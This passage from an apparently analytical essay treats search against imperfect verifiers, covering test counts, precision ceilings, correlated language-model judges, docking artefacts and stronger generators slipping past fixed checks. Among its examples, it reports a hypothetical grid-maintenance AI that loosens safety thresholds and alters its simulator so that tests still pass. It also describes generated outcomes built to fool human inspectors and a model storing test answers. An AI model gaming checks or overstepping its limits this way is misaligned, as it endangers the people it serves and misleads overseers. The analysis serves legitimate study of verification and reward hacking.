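|---|---|---|
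| 1,000 | 6.9/p | 99% |
| 100 | 4.6/p | 95% |
| 10 | 2.4/p | 72% |
| 1 | 0.69/p | 25% |
| 0.1 | 0.095/p | 3.5% |

If spurious candidates are more common than good ones, no N is both larger than 1/p and smaller than 1/q. A search long enough to find a good candidate will probably find a spurious one too, and the chance of success is below 25% for every N.

In another comment, Armstrong supposed that one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren or marketing world, and suggested searching 10¹⁰¹ or 10¹⁰² worlds. With these numbers the window is very wide. The best search size is about 4.6 × 10¹⁰¹, which gives a chance of failure of less than one in a billion billion. A commenter proposed taking the first world that meets the standard instead of the best of N, and Armstrong agreed that this was better. If only good and spurious candidates meet the standard, the first one found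 is good with probability p/(p + q). When good candidates are 100 times as common as spurious ones, this probability is 99%, compared with 95% for the best of N.

Armstrong gave no evidence for his two numbers. One commenter objected that the whole argument relied on an assumption about how common the different kinds of world are. The commenter accepted that the most impressive world is probably not the best one, but said it could still be better than average. Impressiveness might also be unrelated to quality among worlds that pass inspection, in which case the most impressive one would on average be as good as one chosen at random.

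Another commenter offered a reason to side with Armstrong. A world gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, but fooling a human inspector stays about equally hard, so at some point fooling the inspector becomes the easier way to raise the score. This argument is plausible, and it resembles the case of light-tailed true values and heavy-tailed errors, but we can't tell from it where that point is.

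### Shares of what the generator produces

Both p and q are shares of the candidates that the generator produces, so the size of the space alone doesn't determine them. Armstrong uses this in his 25 decisions. His critic noticed that restricting the search to realistic worlds brings in human values, because a world is more likely to arise if people would act to bring it about.

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, which can number in the billions, and the chance of guessing from scratch a set of weights that behaves like ChatGPT is astronomically small. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) instead guessed near the weights of a language model that had already been through pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large and varied body of data. They added a small random number to every weight, tested the altered model, and repeated this many times. They measured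 the *solution density*, the share of these changes that improved the model's score by a given margin.

In a family of models with between 0.5 billion and 32 billion weights, the density of good settings rose steadily with size, and on some tasks most of the random changes helped. The same kind of guessing achieved almost nothing when it started from a model without pretraining. Good settings became common because the guesses came from a better region. Counting the possible weight settings would have been entirely misleading, because pretraining leaves their number unchanged and larger models have more of them.

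Gan and Isola then used random guessing as a training method. They tried thousands of random changes to a model's weights, kept the 50 altered models that did best on a small set of training problems, and answered each new problem by a vote among those models. With equal computing power for training, this method mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning methods, although running 50 models takes 50 times as much computing power as running one. The gains levelled off as the number of guesses grew. They suggest that further improvement may require searching further from the original weights, where good settings may be rare again.

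However, their density measures improvements in test scores, and some of those improvements are shallow. On a set of school mathematics problems, a model with 3 billion weights got 12.3% of the problems right that it had previously solved incorrectly. It gained another 19.0% by fixing the format of answers to problems it had already solved. The changes that helped most on one task also tended to harm others. Someone who wanted a better model all round would therefore count some of these improvements as spurious, so a high solution density doesn't imply a high p.

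### Artefacts in large chemical libraries

Drug discovery provides better evidence about both shares, because chemists can make the winning molecules and test them. There are probably more than 10⁶⁰ possible drug-like molecules, but chemists have found useful ones by testing between a few hundred thousand and a few million. A popular explanation was the base distribution, since chemical collections contained many molecules resembling those found in living things, which proteins have evolved to recognise.

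Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023), in *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, checked this explanation against virtual libraries, which list not-yet-made molecules that a supplier could make to order. In a collection of 3.5 million molecules in stock, 0.42% were nearly identical to a known drug, natural product or metabolite. In a virtual library of about 3 billion, the share was 19,000 times smaller. But screens of virtual libraries found potent molecules, and these didn't resemble natural molecules either. Expanding the library greatly changed the base distribution but apparently didn't make good candidates rare.

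Nobody can make billions of molecules, so chemists first use *docking*, in which a program fits each molecule into a protein's binding site and scores the fit. They then make and test a few hundred of the best-scoring molecules. Lyu and colleagues docked between 344 million and 1.7 billion molecules against each of three receptors, and drew random subsets of different sizes to see how the number of molecules affected the results. Above a million molecules, each tenfold increase improved the scores of the top 5,000 by about the same amount, with no sign of levelling off.

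The very highest scores improved faster than that. Lyu and colleagues found that many of these molecules scored well because of errors in the scoring program and did not fit especially well. Once they had docked 1.3 billion molecules against the sigma-2 receptor, more than 98% of the top 100 were artefacts that the program had modelled in the wrong chemical form. Almost none of the molecules ranked below the top 100,000 were artefacts of this kind.

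Lyu and colleagues explain this with arithmetic. If one molecule in 100,000 is an artefact with a very high score, a library of a million contains 10 of them and a library of a billion contains 10,000. A laboratory that tests the top 100 will waste 10% of its tests in the first case and all of them in the second, even though the share of artefacts is the same. Testing 100 molecules instead of one raises the upper end of the window from 1/q to 100/q, so in this example artefacts fill the laboratory's list once the library reaches about 10 million molecules.

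Chemists can correct an error in the scoring program once they know about it, but these artefacts are too rare to show up in the trial runs that usually precede a large screen, and they vary from protein to protein. Lyu and colleagues therefore suggest testing molecules from a wider range of ranks, with 20 from the top 100, 20 from the next 900 and so on down to rank one million. In their simulations of the largest libraries, this reduced the share of artefacts among the tested molecules from 100% to between 25% and 50%.

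Another remedy is to score the best molecules again with a different method, which probably has different errors. *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024), described in Practical Fragments' *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024), examines several such methods. The researchers took 128 very high-scoring molecules from a screen of 1.7 billion against AmpC, a bacterial enzyme that breaks down antibiotics. A second scoring method flagged 39 of them as suspicious. None of the 39 affected the enzyme in the laboratory at the highest concentration tested, while 51 of the other 89 did. A slower method flagged 37 of the 39 without rejecting any working molecule, but another flagged at most 24 and rejected nine that worked.

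About 30% of these AmpC molecules were artefacts, compared with 98% for sigma-2, so the problem varies a lot between proteins. Larger libraries have still been useful. In *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025), moving from 99 million molecules to 1.7 billion doubled the share of tested molecules that worked against AmpC. However, the smaller screen had tested only 44 molecules, and the study found that hit rates stabilized only after several hundred tests.

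Mailhot, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, made a fairer comparison, with 187 tested molecules from each of two libraries. The library of 1.7 billion molecules yielded 11 fairly strong inhibitors of AmpC, and the library of 13.2 billion yielded 27. The best inhibitor from the larger library was almost four times as potent as the best from the smaller one. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* reports more potent molecules from a library of 2.6 billion than from one of 7 million, although the smaller screen tested only 34 molecules.

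In the experience of Mailhot and colleagues, molecules ranked around the top one in 100,000 are most likely to work, and artefacts start to appear beyond the top one in a million, so they did not simply test the highest scorers. They also considered only the 360 million of the 13.2 billion molecules that were negatively charged, because AmpC binds almost nothing else. In the earlier AmpC screen, most of the few top-scoring molecules without a negative charge scored well because of errors in the scoring program. The restriction therefore increased the share of good candidates and reduced the share of artefacts, much as Armstrong hoped his 25 decisions would.

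### How many tests a large space needs

The laboratories could run only a fixed number of tests while their libraries grew. If the number of tests can grow too, it doesn't have to grow nearly as fast as the space.

Suppose that each test is a randomly chosen case, such as an input to a program together with the correct output. Call a candidate bad if it fails on at least a fraction ε of all cases. A bad candidate passes n independent tests with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than exp(−εn). The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, a rule known as the *union bound*. For a space of |S| candidates, the chance that any bad one passes every test is therefore at most |S| × exp(−εn). To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have

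n ≥ (ln |S| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible programs of 10,000 bits, a number with 3,011 digits. With ε and δ both at 1%, the formula gives about 694,000 tests. If a program passes all of them, we can be 99% sure it is right on more than 99% of inputs, regardless of how we found it. Doubling the number of possible programs adds only 69 tests. Even squaring it, by allowing programs of 20,000 bits, only doubles the number of tests.

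The formula can greatly overestimate how many tests are needed. In the leap-year problem, it gives about 37,600 random tests to exclude every behaviour that is wrong in at least three years of the 400-year cycle, but testing each year once would exclude every wrong behaviour.

A search that looks at only part of the space needs fewer tests. If a generator writes a million programs independently of the tests, |S| can be a million instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, and 1,842 tests are enough. Each doubling of the search, or each additional bit of optimisation pressure, requires another 69 tests. A stronger search of this kind doesn't have to return more spurious solutions if tests are added at that rate.

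The bound requires many more tests if the generator learns from the results. Suppose the generator writes 1,000 programs one after another, and after each one finds out whether that program passed more tests than the last. Depending on the answers, it could write either of two programs second, any of four third, and so on, for a total of about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible programs. The bound has to cover every program the generator might write, which takes about 69,800 tests, compared with about 1,150 for 1,000 programs written without feedback. With feedback, the number of tests grows in proportion to the number of rounds instead of its logarithm, and it grows faster if the feedback is more detailed.

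The bound for the whole space remains valid even if the generator sees every test, because it covers every program the generator could choose. But it holds only if we fix the space before drawing the tests and count every program in it, including any that just store answers in a table. A table for n yes-or-no tests takes about n bits, and if the space includes programs of that length, the formula requires about 69n tests, many more than the table can hold. Codex could store the outputs of its visible tests because there were so few of them compared with the length of the program it could write.

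More tests help only if they measure what matters. A marketing world does well on every question its inspectors might ask, so more questions of the same kind will never exclude it. The bound also allows rare failures. To exclude programs that fail on one input in a million, ε must be a millionth, and the number of tests for 10,000-bit programs rises to about 6.9 billion. The bound also only keeps bad candidates out, so the search still has to draw roughly 1/p candidates to find a good one.

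### How much a designer has to specify in advance

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* reaches a much more pessimistic result. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy consider a designer who writes down a proxy for what the designer wants. An agent then learns exactly how its environment works and takes the course of action with the highest expected proxy score. The designer cannot correct the proxy after writing it.

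Their example is an AI that maintains the software of a power grid. The proxy rewards it for having few outages and for passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the AI loosens the thresholds, then changes the simulator so that the software still passes. A designer who foresaw this could forbid it, but there may be far too many failures of this kind to foresee them all.

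Marklund and colleagues compare an agent that acts without any knowledge of its environment or its designer's wishes with a very capable agent that pursues a random goal. The uninformed agent is useless but fairly harmless, like a robot with random controls that falls over and stays there. The capable agent is much worse, because it may rearrange the world into something nobody wants. They assume that its true value will be close to zero on a scale from −1 to 1, well below the value of the useless agent, and they call any performance below a threshold between the two catastrophic.

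Their first theorem gives the least information about the designer's true preferences that the proxy must contain if the agent is to reach the threshold:

bits ≥ D / attainability.

The *attainability* of an outcome is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments in which the agent might find itself. The formula uses the most attainable outcome. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one with the threshold as its probability of heads and one with a lower baseline:

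D = threshold × log₂(threshold / baseline) + (1 − threshold) × log₂((1 − threshold) / (1 − baseline)).

The baseline is the average true value that comes from pursuing the best random goal, plus half its standard deviation.

They also prove a simple case that makes the reason clearer. Each outcome is randomly safe or unsafe, few are safe, and the outcomes fall at random into a billion groups. After the designer writes the proxy, only the outcomes in one randomly chosen group remain possible, and the agent takes the one with the highest proxy score. Since the designer can't know which group it will be, a safe outcome needs to have the highest score in a large share of the groups. To achieve this more often than by luck, the designer has to supply at least D bits of information per group on average. Because safety is random, information about one group doesn't help with any other, so the total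 is at least a billion times D bits.

If the threshold is 0.5 and the baseline is 0.01, D is about 2.33 bits. If the most attainable outcome has a chance of one in a billion, the proxy must contain at least 2.3 billion bits of information about the designer's preferences. That is less than 300 megabytes, which fits easily on a phone. The true requirement could be much higher, but the theorem does not rule out a safe proxy of this size.

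Marklund and colleagues use different inputs and get an impossible amount of data. In the software example, an outcome is a complete record of everything the agent will observe. They suggest that specifying one might take terabytes, and this is multiplied by millions or billions of outcomes. But the theorem depends only on the information needed to pick out a safe outcome. If one outcome in 100 is safe, this takes about 7 bits, however long the full record is. It would take terabytes only if the probability that a random outcome is safe had trillions of zeros after the decimal point. The theorem doesn't establish whether safe outcomes are that rare.

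The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, which isn't true of human preferences. Under this assumption, a designer who explained that one future was good would convey nothing about the value of another that differed only in the position of one grain of sand. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and prove a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into known clusters. All outcomes in a cluster have the same value, but the values of different clusters are still independent. The formula stays the same, except that it uses the attainability of a whole cluster, meaning the chance that the agent could bring about some outcome in it.

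They argue that this makes little difference, because similar outcomes are probably about equally attainable. In their extreme version of this assumption, either every outcome in a cluster is attainable or none is, so a cluster is no easier to reach than a single outcome. The result is very sensitive to this assumption. Suppose each cluster contains a billion outcomes, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable. If either all of them are attainable or none are, the designer still has to supply 2.3 billion bits. If their chances are independent, the agent can reach at least one outcome in the cluster 63% of the time, and the minimum falls to less than four bits. Real clusters are presumably somewhere in between. General principles that apply to many clusters at once, such as the principle that it's bad to kill people, would reduce the requirement further, but neither calculation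 includes them.

The pessimistic conclusion also depends on the designer having to specify everything in advance. In the simple case, a designer who could wait until chance had picked the group would need to supply only about 2.3 bits. This helps explain the contrast with the union bound, where every test gives a true verdict on what a candidate does. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent should keep learning what its designer wants and ask about outcomes it is unsure of. This should greatly reduce the amount to specify, but it relies on the designer's judgement of those outcomes, which a marketing world exploits.

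Their third theorem, *Goldilocks' Law*, shows that even a very poor proxy can be useful to an agent that doesn't optimise it too hard. The agent starts from a random choice among the policies that look best without any information. It then shifts towards policies with higher proxy scores, subject to a penalty that grows as it moves away from this starting point. The weight on the proxy score relative to the penalty sets the optimisation pressure. However few bits the designer can supply, there is some proxy and some positive amount of pressure with which the agent does better than any uninformed policy, provided only that some of the policies it starts from may be better than others. The theorem does not establish how much better the agent will do, or how a designer could find the right amount of pressure without already being able to measure true value.

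## What an imperfect verifier can do when good solutions are rare

A search for rare good candidates must check many bad ones, and even a careful verifier will accept some of them. The leap-year tests accept 99% of right programs and 10% of wrong ones. When 60% of the submitted programs were right, about 94% of the accepted ones were right. If only one program in 1,000 had been right, the same tests would have accepted about 100 wrong programs for every right one.

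The share of accepted candidates that are good is called *precision*. Let p be the share of all candidates that are good, t the true-accept rate and f the false-accept rate. A share tp of all candidates are good and pass the check, and a share f(1 − p) are bad and pass it, so

precision = tp / (tp + f(1 − p)).

It is often easier to think in odds. Passing a check multiplies the odds that a candidate is good by t/f, whatever the odds were before. Passing the leap-year tests multiplies them by 9.9, which is enough if most programs are right but far too little if very few are.

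Suppose one candidate in a million is good, and the verifier accepts every good candidate and only 0.1% of bad ones. Out of a million candidates, it accepts one good one and about 1,000 bad ones, so only about one in a thousand of the candidates it accepts is good. For 90% of them to be good, it would have to accept only about one in 9 million bad candidates.

### The precision ceiling

Drawing more candidates doesn't solve this problem. Iyengar gives an exact formula for a search that draws N candidates for a task and returns one at random from those the verifier accepts. Let a = tp be the share of candidates that are both good and accepted, and s = a + f(1 − p) the share that are accepted at all. If the candidates are independent, the chance of returning a good one is

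S_N = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

To see why, suppose we shuffle the candidates and return the first one that passes. The first factor is the precision, the chance that a candidate that passes is good. The second is the chance that at least one candidate passes. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, so success levels off at a/s, the *precision ceiling*.

The table gives the chance of success when one candidate in a million is good and t = 1.

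| False-accept rate | 1,000 candidates | 100,000 candidates | 10 million candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 9 million | 0.1% | 9.5% | 90% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 9.1% | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 6.1% | 9.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.06% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The rows are almost the same for a small search. Iyengar proves that the loss from false accepts is at most N × f, because an imperfect verifier can only do worse than one with no false accepts if at least one bad candidate gets through. While N × f is small, the two verifiers therefore perform almost equally well. But when good candidates are rare, a search that small is unlikely to find one. With f at 1 in 1,000, it typically takes about a thousand draws for a bad candidate to pass and about a million to find a good one.

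The ceiling applies to searches that treat all accepted candidates alike. A search that returns the highest-scoring candidate is limited by the precision among the top-scoring candidates, which may be higher or lower than the precision among all accepted candidates.

The ceiling also limits how far a weak model can catch up with a strong one by trying more often. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) tested this on short Python programming tasks, using a benchmark's original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to judge correctness. For some of the weaker models, programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts. With that verifier, those models could not have matched GPT-4o however many times they tried.

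### Coverage and selection

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) made the gap between finding a good answer and recognising it well known. In this study, the small Llama model found right answers to 82.9% of a set of competition mathematics problems with 100 answers per problem, and to 98% with 10,000. The study also tested picking a final answer by majority vote, by a reward model's score, and by a vote weighted with those scores. The method that gained most from the extra answers raised its accuracy from 40.50% to 41.41%.

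A majority vote returns the most common answer, so it can't benefit from a right answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts. The reward model could in principle have picked out the rare right answers, and some of them seem to have had sound reasoning behind them. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions with right answers to easier, school-level problems, and over 90% had valid reasoning. Even on problems where right answers were rare, most of those answers were not lucky guesses.

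Coverage rises more slowly than a model's average accuracy suggests, because problems differ in difficulty. The same Llama model solves the average competition problem 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would cover 96% of the problems, but Iyengar calculates that ten attempts cover only 61%. The model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. For those problems p is tiny, so the verifier has to be far more accurate than it does for the average problem.

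Brown and colleagues found that extra attempts helped much more on software tasks. A DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. But a fix counted as successful if it passed the same tests that selected it, so we can't tell from this result whether the tests accepted any incorrect fixes.

### Rejecting good candidates

The software tests could also reject correct solutions. Brown and colleagues found that for 11.3% of the issues, the tests could give different results for the same fix on different runs. For 35 of 122 programming contest problems, the tests rejected at least one solution that the dataset listed as correct, often because they accepted only one of several valid outputs.

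In the formula, halving t has about the same effect on a long search as halving p. The search needs about twice as many candidates to find a good one that passes, and the odds that an accepted candidate is good fall by half. False rejections are usually less of a problem than false accepts, because a search can draw again after a false rejection but normally stops after a false accept.

A search with only one attempt can't replace a solution that the verifier rejects. Iyengar examined a language model that judged fixes for software issues. With one attempt per issue, submitting every fix resolved 32.5% of the issues, while submitting only those the model rated above 0.5 resolved 25.1%. His planning method therefore used no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

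False rejections also do more damage when the verifier guides the search before solutions are complete. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) studied a search that writes several versions of each step of a solution and keeps those a learned verifier rates highest. On the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, one such search had 7 percentage points more coverage than plain sampling when each produced one solution, but 24 points less when each produced 32. On the easiest level, it was only 3 points behind with 32 solutions.

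Coverage doesn't depend on choosing a final answer, so the verifier must have caused the loss by discarding good candidates during the search. In 77% to 89% of the failures that Yu and colleagues analysed, the search had found a valid partial solution at some step but kept only invalid ones. Plain sampling wastes more effort on hopeless attempts, but a single verifier error can't eliminate every promising attempt.

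### Combining several checks

Most single checks can't achieve a false-accept rate of 1 in 9 million, so the obvious remedy is to use several. Suppose that each check accepts every good candidate and 10% of the bad ones, and that the checks make their errors independently. A bad candidate then passes seven checks with probability 1 in 10 million. If one candidate in a million is good, precision is about 91%. If good candidates were ten times rarer, adding an eighth check would keep precision the same.

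Seven mediocre checks would thus solve a problem that looked hopeless, as long as they accept nearly every good candidate. If each check rejected 10% of the good ones, only 48% would pass all seven. Precision would fall to 83%, and the search would take about twice as long.

Independence is much harder to get. Suppose one bad candidate in 1,000 has a flaw that all seven checks miss, and the checks are otherwise independent. Each check can still have a false-accept rate of 10%, but together they accept just over 0.1% of bad candidates. Precision is then back to about one in a thousand, and adding more checks that miss the same flaw won't improve it.

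In this example the correlation between any two checks' errors is only 0.009, which would be easy to miss. Direct testing would also be difficult, because to be 95% confident that the combined false-accept rate is below 1 in 9 million, one would need to run about 27 million known bad candidates through the checks without a single false accept.

The correlations measured between language models acting as judges are far larger. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implied, contradicted or was neutral towards another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% if their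 errors had been independent.

Kohli summarises the overlap as a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation between errors),

where k is the number of judges. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6. Some of the overlap may come from the choice of items, because Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagreed, and a model that differs from the majority there may have a reasonable case. But grouping the items by how much people disagreed explained only a small part of the shortfall in the panel's accuracy.

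The errors of more accurate judges aren't necessarily less correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models pick the better of two responses. Ten judges built from five small open models had an average error correlation of 0.21 and provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their error correlation was 0.56. For two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time, this correlation implies that the second would catch only about 40% of the first one's errors, compared with 92% if their errors were independent.

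Strong and weak models made less similar errors. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six frontier ones, the number of effective votes, which measures how much independent evidence a panel provides, doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. But a panel can gain independence by adding judges that are often wrong. On that dataset, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel did best.

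Panels can still be useful, although in Kohli's tests the best single judge did about as well as the whole panel or better. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used language models to check labels for e-commerce, a panel of 21 judges, equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, was more accurate than any of its members. Adding a new prompt for the same family of models helped little there, while adding a new family helped more. But two or three independent votes are far fewer than the seven independent checks that the one-in-a-million search needs.

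### When asking more judges helps

Instead of requiring every check to pass, many systems ask several judges and go with the majority. Whether this raises precision depends on how a majority vote changes the two acceptance rates. Let T₁ and F₁ be the true-accept and false-accept rates with one judge call, and Tₖ and Fₖ the rates for a majority of k calls. Iyengar shows that the vote lowers the precision ceiling exactly when

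Fₖ / F₁ > Tₖ / T₁,

which means that it multiplies false accepts by more than it multiplies true accepts.

This can happen because a majority vote over many calls makes the more likely verdict on each answer nearly certain. Suppose that 60% of wrong answers are plausible enough to pass 75% of calls, and the other 40% pass only 5% of calls. A single call then accepts 47% of wrong answers. A vote over very many calls accepts all of the plausible ones and none of the others, so F rises from 47% to 60%. If 90% of right answers always pass and the rest never do, voting leaves T at 90%. If 40% of answers are right before verification, the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%.

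Suppose instead that every right answer passes 60% of calls. Voting then raises T from 60% to 100%, a larger proportional increase than in F, so the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%. An increase in false accepts therefore doesn't by itself show that voting has made things worse.

Iyengar found both patterns in the verdicts of eight language-model judges. On MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges. If the judges had been independent, with the same average false-accept rate, about 15% would have passed. Going from one call to nine increased false accepts by 5.2% but true accepts by only 2.6%. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, although the average ceiling over all problems and the success rate barely changed.

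On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine judge calls reduced false accepts by a quarter and increased true accepts by 7%. The ceiling rose on 86% of the questions. The success rate rose by 1.2 percentage points with 4 candidate answers, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. The gain grows with the number of candidates because a higher ceiling matters little until the search is close to it. Before paying for more judge calls, someone could check the condition on a small set of answers already known to be right or wrong.

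Asking a verifier a different question can help when collecting more votes on the same question does not. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) compares two ways for a language model to check solutions to problems from the Putnam mathematics competition. One collects 16 verdicts on the whole solution. The other lists possible errors and collects 16 verdicts on whether each is real and substantial. For both methods, the researchers used 100 valid solutions to set a threshold meant to reject at most 5% of valid work.

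With whole-solution verdicts, this threshold rejected none of 58 flawed solutions. At least two of the 100 valid solutions had all 16 verdicts against them, so even unanimous rejection was not strong enough evidence. Checking each proposed error rejected 45 of the 58 flawed solutions, along with 2 of 50 valid ones. Passing this check multiplies the odds that a solution is valid by about 4.3, whereas passing the whole-solution vote left them unchanged. Even so, if one candidate in a million were good, reaching 90% precision would take about eleven independent checks of that quality.

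### The cost of accepting a bad candidate

So far a search that returns a bad candidate has been no worse than one that returns nothing. Often it is much worse, because a program with a hidden bug may cost more than a missing program. Stroebl and colleagues gave a right program a value of 1, an accepted wrong program a cost of c, and no program a value of 0. They ignored the cost of computing. Another attempt is then worthwhile only if

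chance of accepting a right program > c × chance of accepting a wrong one.

These chances change from one attempt to the next because some tasks are harder than others. The search soon finds a passing program for the easy tasks, so the tasks still open after several attempts are mostly hard ones, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. If all tasks were alike, the chances would stay the same, and a search worth starting would be worth continuing until something passed.

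Stroebl and colleagues built a simple model of this, with figures based on the measured performance of Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58% of tasks are easy and the model solves them with probability 0.87 per attempt. The rest are hard, with probability 0.13. The tests accept every right program and 25% of wrong ones. Working through these figures gives the following results for each attempt, provided that the tests have rejected all earlier ones:

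| Attempt | Easy tasks among those still open | Chance of accepting a right program | Chance of accepting a wrong program | Highest cost c at which the attempt is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 56% | 11% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 17% | 26% | 19% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 3% | 15% | 21% | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.5% | 13% | 22% | 0.62 |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, it is best to stop after two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, one attempt is best. If it does ten times as much, it is best not to try at all, because even the first attempt is expected to do more harm than good.

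With real programs from four models, the best number of attempts was at most five when the harm from accepting a wrong program was four times the benefit of accepting a right one. When the harm was large enough, the best number was zero. These were small models on short tasks, and some models' best number was much higher when false accepts did little harm. The numbers are out of date, but the rule for stopping applies to any generator and verifier. In the one-in-a-million search with a false-accept rate of 0.1%, starting is worthwhile only if the harm from a false accept is less than a thousandth of the benefit of a good candidate.

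Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found the same pattern when human experts checked mathematical solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted. When the model had needed two attempts to pass the verifier, 28% of the accepted solutions were wrong, compared with 35% for three or four attempts and 49% for five to eight. Two language models used to judge the solutions gave much lower error rates, only 24% and 13% in the last group.

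A simplified calculation explains the direction of the trend. Suppose that the verifier accepts every right solution, and that one attempt in N passes. The share of accepted solutions that are wrong is then

f × (N − 1) / (1 − f).

With a false-accept rate of 5%, the predicted share of accepted solutions that are wrong is 5% for N = 2, 37% for N = 8 and 100% for N = 20, where false accepts alone would account for every solution that passes. The measured increase was much less steep. One likely reason is that the number of attempts before a pass is a noisy measure of difficulty, since a model can be unlucky on an easy problem. The false-accept rate may also differ between problems. The trend still matters for training because developers often use accepted solutions as examples, and the least reliable examples come from the hard problems that only a longer search can solve.

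### When new discoveries get rarer

In open-ended research, the share of good candidates can fall because the search has already found many of them. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) analyses a system that generates candidate results, adds those the verifier accepts to an archive, and retrains on the archive. The system tends to find the most likely results early. Later it may still produce plenty of valid results, but more and more of them are already in the archive.

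For such a system, the p that matters is the share of candidates that are both good and new. Suppose that at most a share c of the new additions may be bad. The false-accept rate must then satisfy

f ≤ (t × share of new good candidates × c) / (share of bad candidates × (1 − c)).

Suppose that half of all candidates are bad, that the verifier accepts every good one, and that we allow at most 10% of additions to the archive to be bad. If 1% of candidates are new and good, then f, the share of bad candidates the verifier accepts, can be at most 0.22%. If only 1 in 10,000 is new and good, the limit falls to 0.0022%. A verifier that was accurate enough at the start can therefore add mostly bad candidates later, even if its error rate stays the same.

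How quickly the limit tightens depends on how unevenly the generator produces the good results. Avestimehr and colleagues study the case where the probability of the k-th most likely result is proportional to k^(−α), with α above 1. The number of candidates needed to find D different results is then proportional to D^α. If α is 2, doubling the number of discoveries roughly doubles the candidates needed to find the next one. The false-accept rate the system can tolerate therefore halves, as long as the share of bad candidates stays the same.

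These results are theoretical, not measurements of a working research system. They count a false accept every time it recurs but each good result only once, so a system that removes duplicates might do better than the formula suggests. But retraining could make matters worse, because training on a false result in the archive can make the generator produce that result and similar ones more often. Avestimehr and colleagues show that continually pulling the generator back towards a fixed base distribution limits this drift, but the false results stay in the archive.

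## What happens when the generator gets stronger and the verifier stays the same

The calculations so far used a fixed false-accept rate for each verifier. But the leap-year tests showed that this rate also depends on the generator, so changing the generator can change the rate even if the verifier stays the same.

The verifier can accept a larger share of the generator's errors for two reasons. A more capable generator makes subtler mistakes, which are harder to catch even if the generator was never trained against the verifier. Training against a verifier also makes a generator produce more of whatever the verifier accepts, including errors. This effect of training can occur as easily in a weak model as in a strong one.

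### Subtler mistakes

Stroebl and colleagues noticed that tests accept a larger share of the wrong programs from better models. Iyengar confirmed this on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, again using a much larger set of tests to judge correctness. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and false-accept rate was 0.97, where 1 means identical orderings. On a second set of Python problems, it was 0.95 across ten models.

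When the generator gets stronger, the false-accept rate (the share of wrong programs that pass the tests) can rise even though a smaller share of the accepted programs is wrong. Suppose a weak generator writes 100 programs, of which 10 are right, 88 are obviously broken and 2 have a subtle bug that the tests miss. The false-accept rate is 2 in 90, or 2.2%. A stronger generator writes the same two subtle bugs, but only 4 of its 100 programs are obviously broken and 94 are right. The false-accept rate rises to 2 in 6, or 33%, only because there are fewer obviously broken programs. The share of accepted programs that are wrong falls from 17% to 2%.

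The higher rate does matter if people give the stronger generator harder tasks. Suppose both generators are right 10% of the time, each on tasks that are hard for it, and the tests accept every right program. With a false-accept rate of 1.5%, 88% of accepted programs are right. With a rate of 31%, only 26% are. (The real rate on harder tasks could be higher or lower than 31%, since it depends on the tasks too.)

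For reward models, setting a separate passing score for each generator partly fixes the problem. Iyengar compared wrong answers to competition mathematics problems from two Llama models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. With a fixed passing score, 16 of 19 reward models accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. Iyengar then set each generator's passing score so that 90% of its right answers passed. With these scores, only 9 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often, which is about what chance would produce. The fixed score had let through more of the larger model's wrong answers because all its answers, right or wrong, tended to score higher.

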